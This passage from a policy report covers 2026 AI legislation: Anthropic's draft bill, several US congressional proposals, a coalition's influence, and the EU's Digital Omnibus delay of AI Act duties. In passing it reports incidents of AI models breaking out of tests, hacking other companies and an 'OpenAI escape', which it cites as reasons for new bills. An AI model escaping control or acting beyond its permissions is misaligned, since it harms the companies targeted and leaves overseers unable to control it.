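AI companies are still trying to shape whatever legislation passes. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public call for a power to block unsafe models, and it supports Gebru's and Karpf's warnings about regulatory capture. Safety advocates criticized the bill, so here they and the AI ethics scholars distrusted the same company for much the same reason.

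#### Did the coalition cause the bills?

The legislators mostly point to other causes. Jacobs talks about models that break out of tests and hack other companies, and Beyer about recent incidents and expert warnings. Another proposal, to monitor self-improving AI, responds to the July statement on pacing, which more than 1,300 AI company employees signed, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. Ted Lieu's bill, which would require developers to be able to shut down their models, cites the OpenAI escape and a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported the idea.

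Politicians may prefer to credit events because they don't like to say that an advocacy group changed their mind. But the timing also suggests that the incidents prompted the bills. Congress had heard warnings about extinction since 2023 without producing anything like the SAFE AI Act, then members introduced three strong bills within months of the escapes. The coalition had already existed for almost a year. Most of these bills would probably have appeared without the meeting in New Orleans.

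The coalition may still have affected which politicians felt able to support AI rules. A Utah Republican risks less politically by backing them when evangelical leaders and Bannon also want them, and a Democrat risks less when the AFL-CIO does. Casar and Blackburn both spoke at the Assembly, but that is weak evidence of persuasion, because politicians usually accept invitations from people who already agree with them. The fight over preemption offers better evidence, because some groups defended laws that mattered more to their allies than to themselves.

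### Europe moved the other way

The European Union began 2026 with much stronger rules than the United States had, then delayed many of them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, which was six days before the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin.

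| High-risk AI | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The delay hurt AI ethics groups most because it affected rules on hiring and policing, their central concerns. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to AI safety groups, had applied since August 2025. If the coalition judged the AI Act only by its rules for the most capable models, it could overlook how much its other partners had lost.

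In the summer of 2025, executives from dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission proposed its delay that November, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The missing standards were a real problem, though the companies would have welcomed a delay anyway. More than 120 civil society groups objected to the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings had also turned from safety toward investment, adoption and national sovereignty.

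European lawmakers did add one new prohibition to the amendment. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Musk's chatbot Grok had caused an outcry at the start of the year by producing sexualized images of women and children. As in California, legislators acted faster for victims they could identify, while giving companies more time on other rules.

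European civil society groups were as united against the delay as American groups were against preemption. But the American groups had support from governors and attorneys general, who would have lost power if Congress had overridden state laws. The European groups had no such allies, because many national governments wanted the delay.
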